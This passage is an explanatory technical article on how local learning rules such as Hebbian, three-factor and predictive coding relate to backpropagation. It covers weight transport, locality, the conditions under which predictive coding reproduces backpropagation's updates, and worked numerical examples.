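# How far local learning rules explain what backpropagation learns

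## What is a local learning rule, and what does backpropagation add?

An artificial neural network is made of simple computing units, called neurons, joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs are close to the ones its designers want, and a learning rule is the formula for those changes. Almost all large networks learn by backpropagation, which sends each neuron an error computed from all of the network between it and the output.

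A local learning rule changes a connection using only quantities available at that connection, such as the activity of the two neurons it joins and, in some versions, a signal that reaches the receiving neuron. The brain appears to face this restriction. Bredenberg and Savin (2023) note in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* that a biological synapse can change only through the chemical and electrical signals present at the synapse. Local rules also interest engineers because they would let hardware update all layers in parallel and move less data between them. Local rules and backpropagation share some of their mathematics and agree closely in some settings, but it is less clear whether that agreement helps us understand a trained network.

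The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when the sending neuron repeatedly takes part in firing the receiving one. Baldi and Sadowski (2015) point out in *A Theory of Local Learning* that his book contains no equation, and the word "Hebbian" has been vague ever since. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described backpropagation in *Nature* in 1986. Crick (1989) objected in *The recent excitement about neural networks* that the brain was unlikely to learn this way. Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues were more favourable in their 2020 review, *Backpropagation and the brain*, arguing that the cortex might approximate the errors backpropagation needs through differences in neural activity.

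### The gradient of one layer

Take a network with layers numbered from the input upwards. Layer l receives the activities hₗ₋₁ of the layer below, multiplies them by its weight matrix Wₗ, and applies an activation function f to each result:

zₗ = Wₗ hₗ₋₁, hₗ = f(zₗ)

For any connection, the sending neuron's activity is called presynaptic and the receiving neuron's activity is called postsynaptic. A loss ℓ measures how far the output y lies from the target t. A common choice is half the squared difference, ½(t − y)². Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and the learning rate η sets the step size.

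The weight wᵢⱼ from neuron j to neuron i can affect the loss only through zᵢ, the total input to neuron i. A small increase in wᵢⱼ raises zᵢ by that increase times hⱼ. The chain rule therefore splits the gradient into two factors, one for each end of the connection. Write δᵢ = −∂ℓ/∂zᵢ for the error signal of neuron i, so that a positive error means that more activity in that neuron would lower the loss. Then the update for a whole layer is

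ΔWₗ = η δₗ hₗ₋₁ᵀ

For a single training example, the update to a layer's weights is an outer product, a matrix with one row for each receiving neuron and one column for each sending neuron. Each entry is the receiving neuron's error times the sending neuron's activity. A layer with 100 sending and 50 receiving neurons has 5,000 weights, but 150 numbers, the 100 activities and 50 errors, determine the whole update.

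The presynaptic activity is already present at the connection, so anything non-local must sit in δ. For a linear output neuron with the squared loss, the error is simply t − y. For the layers below,

δₗ = f′(zₗ) ⊙ (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In words, a hidden neuron adds up the errors of the neurons it feeds, weighting each by the strength of the connection to it, and scales the sum by the slope of its own activation function. The slope depends only on the neuron's own input. The sum depends, through repeated use of the formula, on weights and activities in every layer above and on the target. Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*, explain why this is also cheap: the algorithm computes each error once per neuron and reuses it for all the incoming weights, so the full gradient costs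 about as much as a single forward pass.

### Hebbian and three-factor rules

The Hebbian update has the same outer-product shape, with postsynaptic activity where backpropagation has the error:

ΔW = η z hᵀ

Here h is the presynaptic activity of the layer. Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin (2025), in *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning*, use the postsynaptic value before the activation function is applied, as in this formula. Other writers use the value afterwards, which is the same in a linear network. The update is anti-Hebbian if it has a minus sign, meaning that it weakens the connection between two neurons that are active together.

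Left alone, the Hebbian rule is unstable. Because z = Wh, the update equals ηWhhᵀ, which enlarges the weights along whatever inputs they already amplify. Something has to push back. Oja's rule adds a correction to the Hebbian term that keeps the weights bounded. In machine learning the usual device is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction γ at each step. The full update then has two parts,

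ΔW = G − γW

where G is the learning signal, the part that remains when weight decay is left out. For gradient descent G is ηδhᵀ, and for the Hebbian rule it is ηzhᵀ. Weight decay is itself local, since each connection needs only its own current weight.

Between the Hebbian rule and backpropagation lie the three-factor rules. Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, write them in the general form

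ẇ = F(M, pre, post)

where ẇ is the rate at which a weight changes and M is a modulator that comes from outside the two neurons, for example a chemical signal for reward. Many synapses typically share the same M. The third factor need not arrive at once. In the scheme that *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* describes, joint activity leaves a temporary flag at the synapse, called an eligibility trace, and the weight changes only if the modulator arrives while the flag is still there.

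Backpropagation fits this form well. Its update for one connection is the presynaptic activity, times the slope f′ at the receiving neuron, times the error fed back from above. Unusually, every neuron gets its own value of M. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) reports that replacing these separate values with a single global error makes learning slow, and that such learning does not scale with network size. Bredenberg and Savin describe the same problem in REINFORCE, a reward-based rule whose gradient estimates grow noisier as neurons are added.

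### A chain worked by hand

The smallest network that shows the difference is a linear chain of one input, one hidden neuron and one output neuron. Let the input be 1, the first weight 0.5, the second weight 2 and the target 2. The hidden value is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the output is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the output error is 2 − 1 = 1.

For the second weight, gradient descent multiplies the output error by the hidden value, which gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. For the first weight, it needs the hidden neuron's error, which is the output error times the second weight, or 1 × 2 = 2. It multiplies that error by the input, which gives 2 × 1 = 2. The Hebbian rule multiplies the activities at the two ends of each connection, which gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the first weight and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the second.

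If the target is 0 instead and everything else stays the same, the output error becomes −1 and both gradient changes reverse sign. The Hebbian changes stay the same because they don't depend on the target. The table also includes a three-factor rule, which broadcasts the output error to both connections and multiplies each Hebbian change by it. The last column gives the loss after one step with a learning rate of 0.1. The loss starts at 0.5 in every case.

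| Target | Rule | Change to first weight | Change to second weight | Loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Gradient descent | 2 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 2 | Hebbian | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 2 | Three-factor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0 | Gradient descent | −2 | −0.5 | 0.17 |
| 0 | Hebbian | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0 | Three-factor | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.39 |

With a target of 2, the Hebbian rule lowers the loss, but only because the output needed to increase. The three-factor rule gets the signs right for both targets but gets the size of the first weight's change wrong. The signs are right only because the second weight is positive. If it were −2, the output would be −1 and the error, for a target of 2, would be 3. The hidden neuron would have to become less active to raise the output, so gradient descent would change the first weight by −6, while the three-factor rule would change it by +1.5.

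Baldi and Sadowski conclude from this kind of gap that a deep network whose layers learn by local rules, with no information about the targets, may find interesting representations but cannot learn complex input-output functions. This holds even when the top layer has its targets. The lower layers need a route that carries target information back down to them, which Baldi and Sadowski call a learning channel. They measure a channel by the number of bits it supplies about the gradient per weight, divided by the number of operations it requires per weight, and find that backpropagation scores higher than the alternatives they examine.

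### The weight transport problem

In the chain, the correct change to the first weight depended on the number 2, the strength of a different connection. In a full network, the backward step multiplies the errors by Wₗ₊₁ᵀ, the transpose of the forward weights. A computer can use the same stored matrix for both steps. The weight transport problem is that a brain would need a second set of connections running backwards, with strengths that stay matched to the forward ones as they change.

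Whittington and Bogacz note that two-way connections between cortical neurons are more common than chance would predict but not always present, and where they exist, the connection strengths in the two directions would still have to match. Feedback alignment removes this requirement by sending errors back through fixed random weights.

### What counts as local

"Local" has no single meaning, and Baldi and Sadowski insist on first defining which variables are local in a given model. Backpropagation is local only if the backpropagated error counts as a local variable of the receiving neuron, in which case it is a very simple local rule. Most of the interest is therefore in how the error could reach that neuron.

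Spatial locality limits where the information used to change a synapse can come from. The strictest version allows only the activities of the two neurons the synapse connects and its current weight. A looser version also allows signals that reach the neuron from elsewhere. Bredenberg and Savin, who call locality "a slippery concept", accept that even a reward signal spread across the whole brain may count as local, because chemicals such as dopamine deliver a similar signal to individual synapses.

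Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026), in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, define degrees of spatial locality. At degree 1, a layer's rule may use only that layer's own inputs, weights and outputs, and each further degree adds one more layer above. They tested degree 2 on a three-layer network, where only the first layer had no access to the targets. The network classified handwritten digits from a single row of 28 pixels. The rule they discovered reached 67% accuracy, compared with 71% for backpropagation and 63% for backpropagation with the first layer frozen at its random starting weights. Using information from one layer up therefore helped, but no more than a simple fixed code did, since freezing the first layer to the principal components of the data (the directions in which the inputs vary most) gave 68%. The search for the rule was also far from local,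 because it computed gradients through entire training runs.

Locality in time is a separate requirement. The survey *NeuroTrain* (2026) classes spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which the change at a synapse depends on whether the sending or the receiving neuron fires first, as local in both space and time. Ordinary backpropagation has to finish its forward pass and store all the activities before the backward pass can use them. For sequences, each neuron would have to store its activity at many past moments and use those records while errors travel back through time. Lillicrap and colleagues find it much harder to see how the cortex could do this, and they suspect that it relies on approximations such as eligibility traces.

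A third requirement is that a rule not copy the forward weights, and a rule can meet it while failing the others. *Dendritic Localized Learning* (2025) requires all three together, so a rule must avoid copying forward weights, represent error locally, and not strictly separate the forward and backward stages. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) compares ten families of rules on a longer list of backpropagation's assumptions. In that comparison, feedback alignment removes the copied weights but keeps the global error and still makes layers wait for it. Predictive coding, in which activities settle to reduce prediction errors between layers before any weight changes, also removes the copied weights but only partly relaxes the global error. No family in the comparison gives up every assumption and still matches backpropagation's scale and generality.

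### Four tests for a claimed overlap

A claim that a local rule matches backpropagation may concern a single step of training or the finished network. Four tests keep these claims apart:

1. Given the same weights and the same data, does the local rule produce the same updates?
2. Does training end at the same weights?
3. Does it end with the same representations, meaning the patterns of activity that inputs produce in each layer?
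4. Does the local rule correctly predict what happens when the data, the targets or the architecture change?

If a local rule and backpropagation start from the same weights and make exactly equal updates at every step, they produce the same weights and therefore the same representations. Real matches usually hold only approximately, at one stage of training, or for some summary of the weights. In those cases, similar updates may not lead to similar weights, or similar weights to similar representations.

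Updates are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. Bredenberg and Savin show that a sufficiently small step lowers the loss whenever its inner product with the gradient is negative, a condition that half of all possible directions satisfy. Even a high similarity at the first update does not guarantee that two rules reach the same weights. In the chain with target 2, a rule that follows the gradient for the first weight and never changes the second has a first update with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the gradient update. It ends with weights of 1 and 2, while gradient descent in very small steps ends near 0.93 and 2.15. Both networks output 2, but their hidden values differ.

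Summaries of the final weights lose information too. The feature matrix WᵀW shows which input directions a layer amplifies, but it stays the same if the layer's outputs are rotated. Two layers can therefore have the same WᵀW but respond to the same input with different patterns of activity, which the activation function may then turn into different representations.

Two learning rules can also end with the same weights after making different updates throughout training. For example, a single linear neuron with input 1 and target 2 ends with a weight of 2 under any rule that converges on the target, so its final response is no evidence about which rule trained it. Bredenberg and Savin point out that infinitely many loss functions share any given minimum, so a network's final weights cannot by themselves identify the loss it was minimising either.

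The fourth test is the hardest to pass by accident. Koplow and colleagues show that, late in training with weight decay, the learning signal can align with the Hebbian update even when the underlying rule is random and learns nothing, so close alignment is compatible with almost any mechanism. In the smaller case of the chain, we can treat each rule's changes to the two weights as one vector. With target 2, the Hebbian and gradient vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.86, which would look like strong agreement in a large network, but with target 0 the similarity is −0.86.

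## When does predictive coding compute the same updates as backpropagation?

Predictive coding began as a theory of perception in which each area of the cortex predicts the activity of a neighbouring area and passes on the error. Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, adapted it to learn from labelled examples and found that its weight changes can come close to those of backpropagation. Later modifications made the match exact. The significance of these results depends on the conditions they require, some of which are much more natural than others.

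### Energy, settling and weight changes

A predictive coding network gives each layer l a set of values xₗ, which correspond to the total inputs zₗ of an ordinary network. The layer below predicts these values, and the prediction error is the difference:

εₗ = xₗ − Wₗ f(xₗ₋₁)

For the first layer, the input itself takes the place of f(x₀). The energy is half the sum of the squared prediction errors over all layers:

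E = ½ Σₗ ‖εₗ‖²

During learning, the input stays fixed at one end of the network and the target at the other. The values in between change to lower the energy, while the weights stay as they are. A hidden layer's values affect the energy in two places, through their own error and through the error of the layer above. Gradient descent on the energy therefore gives

dxₗ/dt = −εₗ + f′(xₗ) ⊙ (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ εₗ₊₁)

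The term −εₗ pulls a layer towards the prediction from below, and the other term moves it in the direction that reduces the errors above. Settling ends when the two cancel. Only then do the weights change. Since Wₗ affects the energy only through εₗ, its update is

ΔWₗ = η εₗ f(xₗ₋₁)ᵀ

or local error times presynaptic activity. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* sets out both equations in this form.

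Each equation uses only neighbouring quantities. A neuron settles using its own error and the errors one layer up, which reach it through connection weights. The change in a connection depends on the error at its receiving end and the activity at its sending end. Whittington and Bogacz propose a circuit in which separate neurons carry the errors. Each error neuron receives excitation from the neuron that holds the value and inhibition from the prediction, so its activity is the value minus the prediction.

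Without a target, the energy can fall all the way to zero. Every value then equals its prediction, and the network gives the same output as an ordinary network with the same weights. With a target, the network usually cannot remove all the errors, and it settles where

εₗ = f′(xₗ) ⊙ (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ εₗ₊₁)

This is backpropagation's formula for δₗ, with prediction errors in place of error signals. However, backpropagation evaluates it at the forward-pass values zₗ, while predictive coding evaluates it at the settled values xₗ, which the target has already shifted.

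*On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* (Rosenbaum, 2021) shows that this difference cannot disappear while there is still something to learn. If every hidden value stayed exactly at its forward-pass value, every hidden error would be zero and the weights below the output layer would not change. Unmodified predictive coding therefore exactly matches backpropagation only where the gradient is already zero. A useful match requires either approaching that case as a limit or changing the algorithm.

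### Targets that barely move the network

The chain from the first section had an input of 1, weights of 0.5 and 2, and a target of 2. Let x be the hidden value, and give the output error term a weight β:

E = ½(x − 0.5)² + ½β(2 − 2x)²

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the settled value, x = (0.5 + 4β)/(1 + 4β). At β = 1, the hidden value moves from 0.5 to 0.9, so the hidden error is 0.4 and the output error falls from 1 to 0.2. The first weight changes by 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and the second by 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, compared with 2 and 0.5 for backpropagation.

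A smaller β reduces the target's influence on the hidden value. It also shrinks the updates, so the table shows them divided by β, which is equivalent to raising the learning rate.

| β | Settled hidden value | First weight's change, divided by β | Second weight's change, divided by β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.643 | 1.43 | 0.459 |
| 0.01 | 0.519 | 1.92 | 0.499 |
| Limit as β goes to 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

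Even at β = 1, predictive coding's updates have a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the gradient updates, so they point in nearly the same direction, though their sizes differ. They also depend on the target. If the target is 0, the updates at β = 1 are −0.4 and −0.02, with the same signs as the gradient updates, whereas the Hebbian updates stay positive.

Whittington and Bogacz reach this limit through a statistical model in which each layer's values vary around their prediction, and each error is divided by that layer's variance. In the chain, β is the hidden variance divided by the output variance. A large output variance gives the output error little weight, so the target barely changes the hidden values. As the output variance grows relative to the others, and the learning rate grows with it, the weight changes converge to those of backpropagation, however inaccurate the network's predictions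 are. In a test network with one neuron per layer, the angle between the two methods' updates shrank as the output variance rose from 1 to 8 to 256.

The match can also improve without changing the variances. If a network already predicts its targets well, fixing the output at the target moves the hidden values very little. Whittington and Bogacz note that the two algorithms then make similar changes, and that both make none when the predictions are perfect. This agreement is weaker than the one at small β. With a target of 1.1, for example, the chain's output error is 0.1, and gradient descent would change the weights by 0.2 and 0.05. Predictive coding at β = 1 changes them by 0.04 and about 0.011. Its update is almost parallel to gradient descent's but about a fifth the size. In a network with several outputs, settling can shrink some output errors more than others, so the direction may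 differ too.

Task accuracy shows little about how closely the updates match. Whittington and Bogacz trained predictive coding networks with two hidden layers of 600 neurons on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using output variances of 1 and 100. Both versions reached zero training error and a validation error of 1.7% to 1.8%, as did backpropagation. Rosenbaum compared the updates in a five-layer network on the same data. Unmodified predictive coding again matched backpropagation's accuracy, but after more than 100 settling steps, its updates were close to the gradient in the last two layers and substantially different from it in the first two. Unmodified predictive coding failed to converge on a larger network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

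The small-β limit also has a physical drawback, because the activity of the error neurons approaches zero. Whittington and Bogacz doubt that real neurons, which communicate in discrete spikes, could reliably encode such small errors. They call the convergence "more of a theoretical result" and think the brain is unlikely to implement backpropagation exactly.

*Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation* (Zahid, Guo and Fountas, 2023) shows that raising the output variance without limit is equivalent to shrinking the hidden variances to zero. The input then determines the hidden values exactly. Predictive coding was originally a method for inferring uncertain causes from observations, but in this limit no uncertainty about the hidden values remains.

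### Equilibrium propagation and contrastive Hebbian learning

Two related methods yield the gradient in the same kind of limit. In contrastive Hebbian learning, connections run in both directions and the network settles twice, once with only the input fixed and once with the output also fixed at the target. Each weight then changes by the Hebbian product from the state with the target minus the product from the state without it.

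Xie and Seung proved in 2003 that, in a layered network, this difference approaches backpropagation's update as the feedback connections become very weak. The output is still set to the full value of the target, but this barely affects the hidden layers. The effect shrinks with each layer down, so the lower layers need larger learning rates.

Equilibrium propagation, which Scellier and Bengio introduced in 2017, nudges the output towards the target instead of fixing it there. The network settles to a low point of

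F = E + βℓ

where E is the network's own energy, ℓ is the loss and β is the strength of the nudge. It settles once with β = 0 and once with a small β. At each settled state, the derivative of F with respect to a weight depends only on quantities near that weight. The update is minus the difference between the two derivatives, divided by β.

A short calculation shows why this gives the gradient. Let G(W, β) be the value of F once the network has settled. At a settled state, small changes in the activities leave F unchanged to first order. A small change in β therefore affects G only through the factor in front of the loss, which means that ∂G/∂β = ℓ. For the same reason, ∂G/∂W = ∂F/∂W. Differentiating G by W and β gives the same result in either order, so

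d/dβ (∂F/∂W) = dℓ/dW

with both sides evaluated at the settled state. At β = 0, the left side is what the two settled states measure between them, and the right side is the gradient of the loss.

Predictive coding is a special case because it only has to settle once. Without a target it settles with no errors, so the derivative at β = 0 is zero and there is nothing to subtract. This is why we could divide the chain's updates by β. Millidge, Song and others argued in 2022 that predictive coding, equilibrium propagation and contrastive Hebbian learning all approximate backpropagation in the same limit, where the target moves the activities only infinitesimally.

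The gradient is that of the settling network. If feedback connections influence the activities even without a target, the network's output and gradient both differ from those of a one-way forward pass. In Xie and Seung's result, weak feedback removes this difference. In predictive coding, the difference never arises because the feedback carries only errors, which are zero when there is no target.

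Settling twice also means that learning has to be controlled differently in each phase. Whittington and Bogacz point out that synapses at every level would have to detect whether the target is present and switch between Hebbian and anti-Hebbian changes accordingly. They add that equilibrium propagation would need a global signal to stop learning while the network settles without the target.

### Holding the predictions fixed

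The exact versions of predictive coding let the target have its full effect and change the algorithm instead. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop Along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*, extended the match to any calculation built from differentiable steps, including calculations that branch and rejoin. Their algorithm computes all the predictions in one forward pass before settling begins. Rosenbaum, like Zahid and colleagues, calls this the fixed-prediction assumption. In a layered network, it replaces the settling equation with

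εₗ = xₗ − zₗ, dxₗ/dt = −εₗ + f′(zₗ) ⊙ (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ εₗ₊₁)

The predictions and slopes keep their forward-pass values throughout settling. The output error also stays fixed, at t − y for the squared loss, and the weight updates use the original presynaptic activities. When settling ends, each layer's error satisfies the same formula as δₗ, evaluated at the same forward-pass values. The output error matches backpropagation's from the start, so the error in the layer below matches too, and so on down to the input. Where a calculation branches, each unit sums the errors from all its branches, as the chain rule requires. The match is exact for output errors of any size.

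In the chain, the output error stays at 1 and the hidden error settles at 2 × 1 = 2. The updates are 2 × 1 = 2 for the first weight and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the second, as in backpropagation.

The hidden value settles at 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. Passing this value forward would give an output of 5, much further from the target than the original output of 1. With β = 1, settling raises the chain's energy, as first defined, from 0.5 to 6.5, whereas unmodified predictive coding lowers it to 0.1. Zahid and colleagues show more generally that settling no longer has to follow the gradient of the energy once the predictions are fixed. They also argue that fixing the predictions is not equivalent to taking the output variance to infinity, because in that limit the hidden values stay close to those of the forward pass.

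Changing the hidden variances doesn't change the weight updates under this assumption either. Rosenbaum proves that the weighted errors still settle at the backpropagated gradients, so the uncertainty those variances represent has no effect on learning.

Millidge and colleagues tested the method on convolutional networks for three image datasets, and on two kinds of recurrent network, which process sequences one step at a time. Performance was essentially the same as with backpropagation. The convolutional networks needed about 100 settling steps per update and the larger recurrent network 200, and each step took about as much computation as a backward pass. For sequences, the method had to lay out the network's whole history and send errors back through it, so, like backpropagation, it was not local in time.

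### Changing each weight at the right moment

Song, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Can the Brain Do Backpropagation?*, obtained exact equality without explicitly fixing the predictions. They kept the ordinary settling equation and imposed three conditions:

1. All hidden values start at their forward-pass values, so every hidden error starts at zero.
2. Each layer's incoming weights change at one particular settling step, equal to the number of layers between that layer and the output. The output layer's weights change at step 0, those of the layer below at step 1, and so on.
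3. The settling step size is exactly 1.

In the chain, the output error at step 0 is 1 and the hidden value is still 0.5, so the second weight changes by 0.5. The hidden value then moves by the old second weight times the output error, 2 × 1 = 2. This makes the hidden error 2 at step 1, so the first weight changes by 2. Both weight changes are the same as in backpropagation.

The timing works because a layer's values don't change until the error reaches it from above. For one step, the new error is exactly the backpropagated one and the layers below have not yet changed, so the weight changes match the gradient. With a step size of 1, the chain would never settle if we let it continue with its original weights. Its hidden value would go from 0.5 to 2.5, then to −5.5, then to 26.5.

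Song and colleagues relaxed each condition in small networks trained on MNIST and found that only networks meeting all three had no measurable divergence from backpropagation. Changing only the step size is a milder departure, because it still gives backpropagation, with a learning rate that is multiplied by the step size once for every layer down. In the chain, a step size of 0.5 would give changes of 1 and 0.5.

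The original method needs an external signal to trigger each layer's update. Song and colleagues proposed replacing this signal by having each neuron monitor its own error and update its weights when the error first becomes nonzero after several steps at zero. With a window of four steps, this detected the right time to update in every one of their tests. The network must still finish processing the input before the target appears, and the detector must ignore changes in error caused by the input. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this version is no longer formally equivalent to backpropagation, although the two gave identical results in their experiments. *Predictive Coding Can Do Exact Backpropagation on Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Salvatori, Song and colleagues, 2021) extended the timed updates to those architectures.

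### What the exact versions cost

Rosenbaum's main objection is that the exact versions may just be backpropagation with unnecessary steps. With fixed predictions and a step size of 1, each layer's error changes only once, when the error from the layer above reaches it. Removing the updates that change nothing leaves the ordinary backward pass, line for line. Any neural circuit that could run this version of predictive coding could therefore run backpropagation directly, so it is hard to see why one would be more biologically plausible than the other. Zahid and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about timed updates, which add each backpropagated error to a stored activity and then subtract that activity.

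This objection is strong against the exact algorithms. It is weaker against unmodified predictive coding, because settling does something that backpropagation does not. However, unmodified predictive coding does not compute the exact gradient.

Speed is another problem. Rosenbaum timed several versions on the same networks:

| Method | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 8 seconds | 58 seconds |
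| Fixed predictions, step size 0.1, 20 steps | 29 seconds | 848 seconds |
| Fixed predictions, step size 1, one step per layer | 13 seconds | 300 seconds |

Millidge and colleagues argue that such figures are misleading for the brain or for specialised hardware, where all layers could settle at once without waiting for a sequential sweep. Zahid and colleagues respond with a proof that, starting from the forward pass, an error can move down only one layer per settling step. Reaching a given layer therefore takes at least as many steps as there are layers between it and the output. Even if every layer works in parallel, each step takes as long as the slowest layer. They conclude that predictive coding with either fixed predictions or timed updates cannot be faster than backpropagation, whatever the step size. In their experiments, the similarity to the gradient fell rapidly when the number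 of steps dropped below the number of layers.

The proof assumes networks that start from a forward pass and update in discrete steps, so it does not rule out fast settling in an analogue physical system. But Millidge and colleagues themselves say that fifty passes back and forth would take the brain too long when an animal has to react quickly. They suggest that the brain might stay close to a settled state because successive inputs are usually similar, but they did not test this.

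The versions of predictive coding that match backpropagation exactly also need some of the coordination that local rules are supposed to avoid. With fixed predictions, each neuron must store its forward-pass value while its activity changes. Timed updates require a precise step size and depend on the order in which input and target arrive. These requirements are milder than access to distant weights, but they still apply to the whole network, and the weight update formula does not include them.

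The weight transport problem remains in predictive coding, in a different form. Predictions travel up through Wₗ₊₁ and errors travel down through Wₗ₊₁ᵀ, so the upward and downward connections must have matching weights. Zahid and colleagues call this match weight symmetry and consider it easier to achieve than weight transport, because both connections in each pair join the same two neurons. A Hebbian rule would change both by the same amount, keeping them equal if they start equal, and weight decay would gradually remove any initial difference.

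Researchers also had to reverse the direction of predictive coding to compare it with backpropagation. In the original theory, higher layers predict the sensory input below them. In the versions that match backpropagation, predictions start from the input and run toward the label. This reversal weakens the anatomical case for the theory, which rests partly on differences between the brain's forward and backward connections. But Zahid and colleagues report that networks trained in the original direction to generate and classify MNIST digits consistently failed to exceed 80% accuracy.

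### Were the two algorithms unified?

In 2021, popular accounts reported that predictive coding had been "unified" with backpropagation, and some readers concluded that the brain runs backpropagation. The research papers encouraged broad readings. A lay summary of the paper by Song and colleagues describes it as showing for the first time how networks of nerve cells could use backpropagation exactly. Another paper on timed updates is titled *Predictive Coding Can Do Exact Backpropagation on Any Neural Network*.

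The theorems show that certain modified forms of predictive coding produce the same weight changes as backpropagation, and that the unmodified form approaches those changes when the target has almost no influence on the activities. They do not show that the brain meets any of these conditions. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, which proposes its own cortical circuit, calls the result for arbitrary computation graphs an important milestone but says the hypothesis that the brain uses backpropagation is still controversial.

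The equivalence also changes what "prediction error" means. If the errors equal backpropagated gradients, they measure how strongly a change in activity would affect the loss, rather than how surprising each part of the input is, as the phrase suggests. Rosenbaum computed both the prediction errors and the gradients in a large image classifier, using a photograph that the network had correctly labelled as a triceratops. The errors were largest on the animal itself, although nothing about it conflicted with the label. When Rosenbaum gave another photograph a label to which the network assigned a very low probability, the errors became much larger overall. Surprise therefore raises the errors, but anyone looking for error neurons in brain recordings would need to allow for large errors in response to unsurprising input.

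On the first of the four tests, unmodified predictive coding approximates backpropagation's updates, and the versions with fixed predictions or timed updates reproduce them. An exact match at every step also settles the second and third tests. It shows how a network could compute a gradient from signals passed between neighbours, but training then produces the same features that backpropagation would have found from the same starting weights and data. Predictive coding can explain more about a network's representations only if its updates differ from the gradient.

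## What does predictive coding learn when it departs from backpropagation?

The versions of predictive coding that match backpropagation stop the target from shifting the hidden activities before the weights change. Researchers had mostly treated that shift as an unwanted side effect of sending errors through a network. In 2024, Song, Millidge and colleagues argued in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that the shift is the reason predictive coding learns well, and that the brain learns in the same way. Under this principle, which they call prospective configuration, the network first settles into the activities it should have after learning, and the weights then change so that the same input will produce those activities next time.

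### The bear and the river

In one example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Only its expectation of the sound should fall.

The simulated network has one input neuron, one hidden neuron and two output neurons, one for sound and one for smell. The input and all the weights are 1, so both predictions start at 1. The target is 0 for sound and 1 for smell.

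Backpropagation sends the sound error of −1 down to the hidden neuron, which lowers the input weight. The smell prediction depends on the same weight, so it falls too, although it was correct. In predictive coding, the hidden value settles at 2/3 before the weights change. The smell connection then predicts too little, leaving a positive error of 1/3, so its weight increases and offsets most of the drop in the smell prediction. The table gives the weight changes before multiplying by the learning rate, and the predictions after one update at a learning rate of 0.2, the value Song, Millidge and colleagues used.

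| | Backpropagation | Predictive coding |
|---|---|---|
| Change to input weight | −1 | −0.33 |
| Change to sound weight | −1 | −0.44 |
| Change to smell weight | 0 | 0.22 |
| Sound prediction after one update (target 0) | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Smell prediction after one update (target 1) | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Predictive coding also takes a smaller step in this example, so its advantage is smaller than the raw numbers suggest. For each unit of improvement in the sound prediction, the smell prediction falls by 0.56 under backpropagation and 0.17 under predictive coding. Song, Millidge and colleagues measure this interference by target alignment, the cosine similarity between the output error and the change in the output after an update. Target alignment here is 0.87 for backpropagation and 0.99 for predictive coding.

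### Why settling reduces interference

Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, explain the difference using deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. Write r = t − y for the output error and Aₗ for the product of all the weight matrices above layer l. For the output layer, Aₗ is the identity matrix. For one example and a small learning rate, the output changes in proportion to

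Σₗ ‖hₗ₋₁‖² AₗAₗᵀ r (backpropagation)

Σₗ (xₗ₋₁ · hₗ₋₁) AₗAₗᵀ S⁻¹ r (predictive coding)

where h is the activity in the forward pass, x is the settled activity, and S = Σₗ AₗAₗᵀ. In backpropagation, each matrix AₗAₗᵀ stretches the error in the directions that the upper weights amplify, so the output moves partly sideways. In predictive coding, settling first multiplies the error by S⁻¹, the inverse of the sum of those same matrices. If xₗ₋₁ · hₗ₋₁ had the same value in every layer, the distortions would cancel and the output would move straight towards the target. In the bear's network, the two values are 1 and 2/3, which is why the smell prediction still falls slightly.

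### Settling as a second-order step

Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss. Second-order methods also use its curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. Settling makes predictive coding's weight updates depend on curvature too, even though each neuron responds only to nearby errors.

In the two-weight chain from the first section, settling moved the hidden value from 0.5 to 0.9. That shift of 0.4 equals 2/(1 + 4), where 2 is the backpropagated error, 4 is the curvature of the output loss, and 1 comes from the penalty on moving the hidden value. A Newton step, which divides the error by the curvature alone, would move the hidden value by 0.5, so the penalty shortens the step. Trust-region methods also use curvature to choose a step, but limit its length to the region where their approximation of the loss is reliable. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*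 (Innocenti, 2025) shows that predictive coding approximates a trust-region method.

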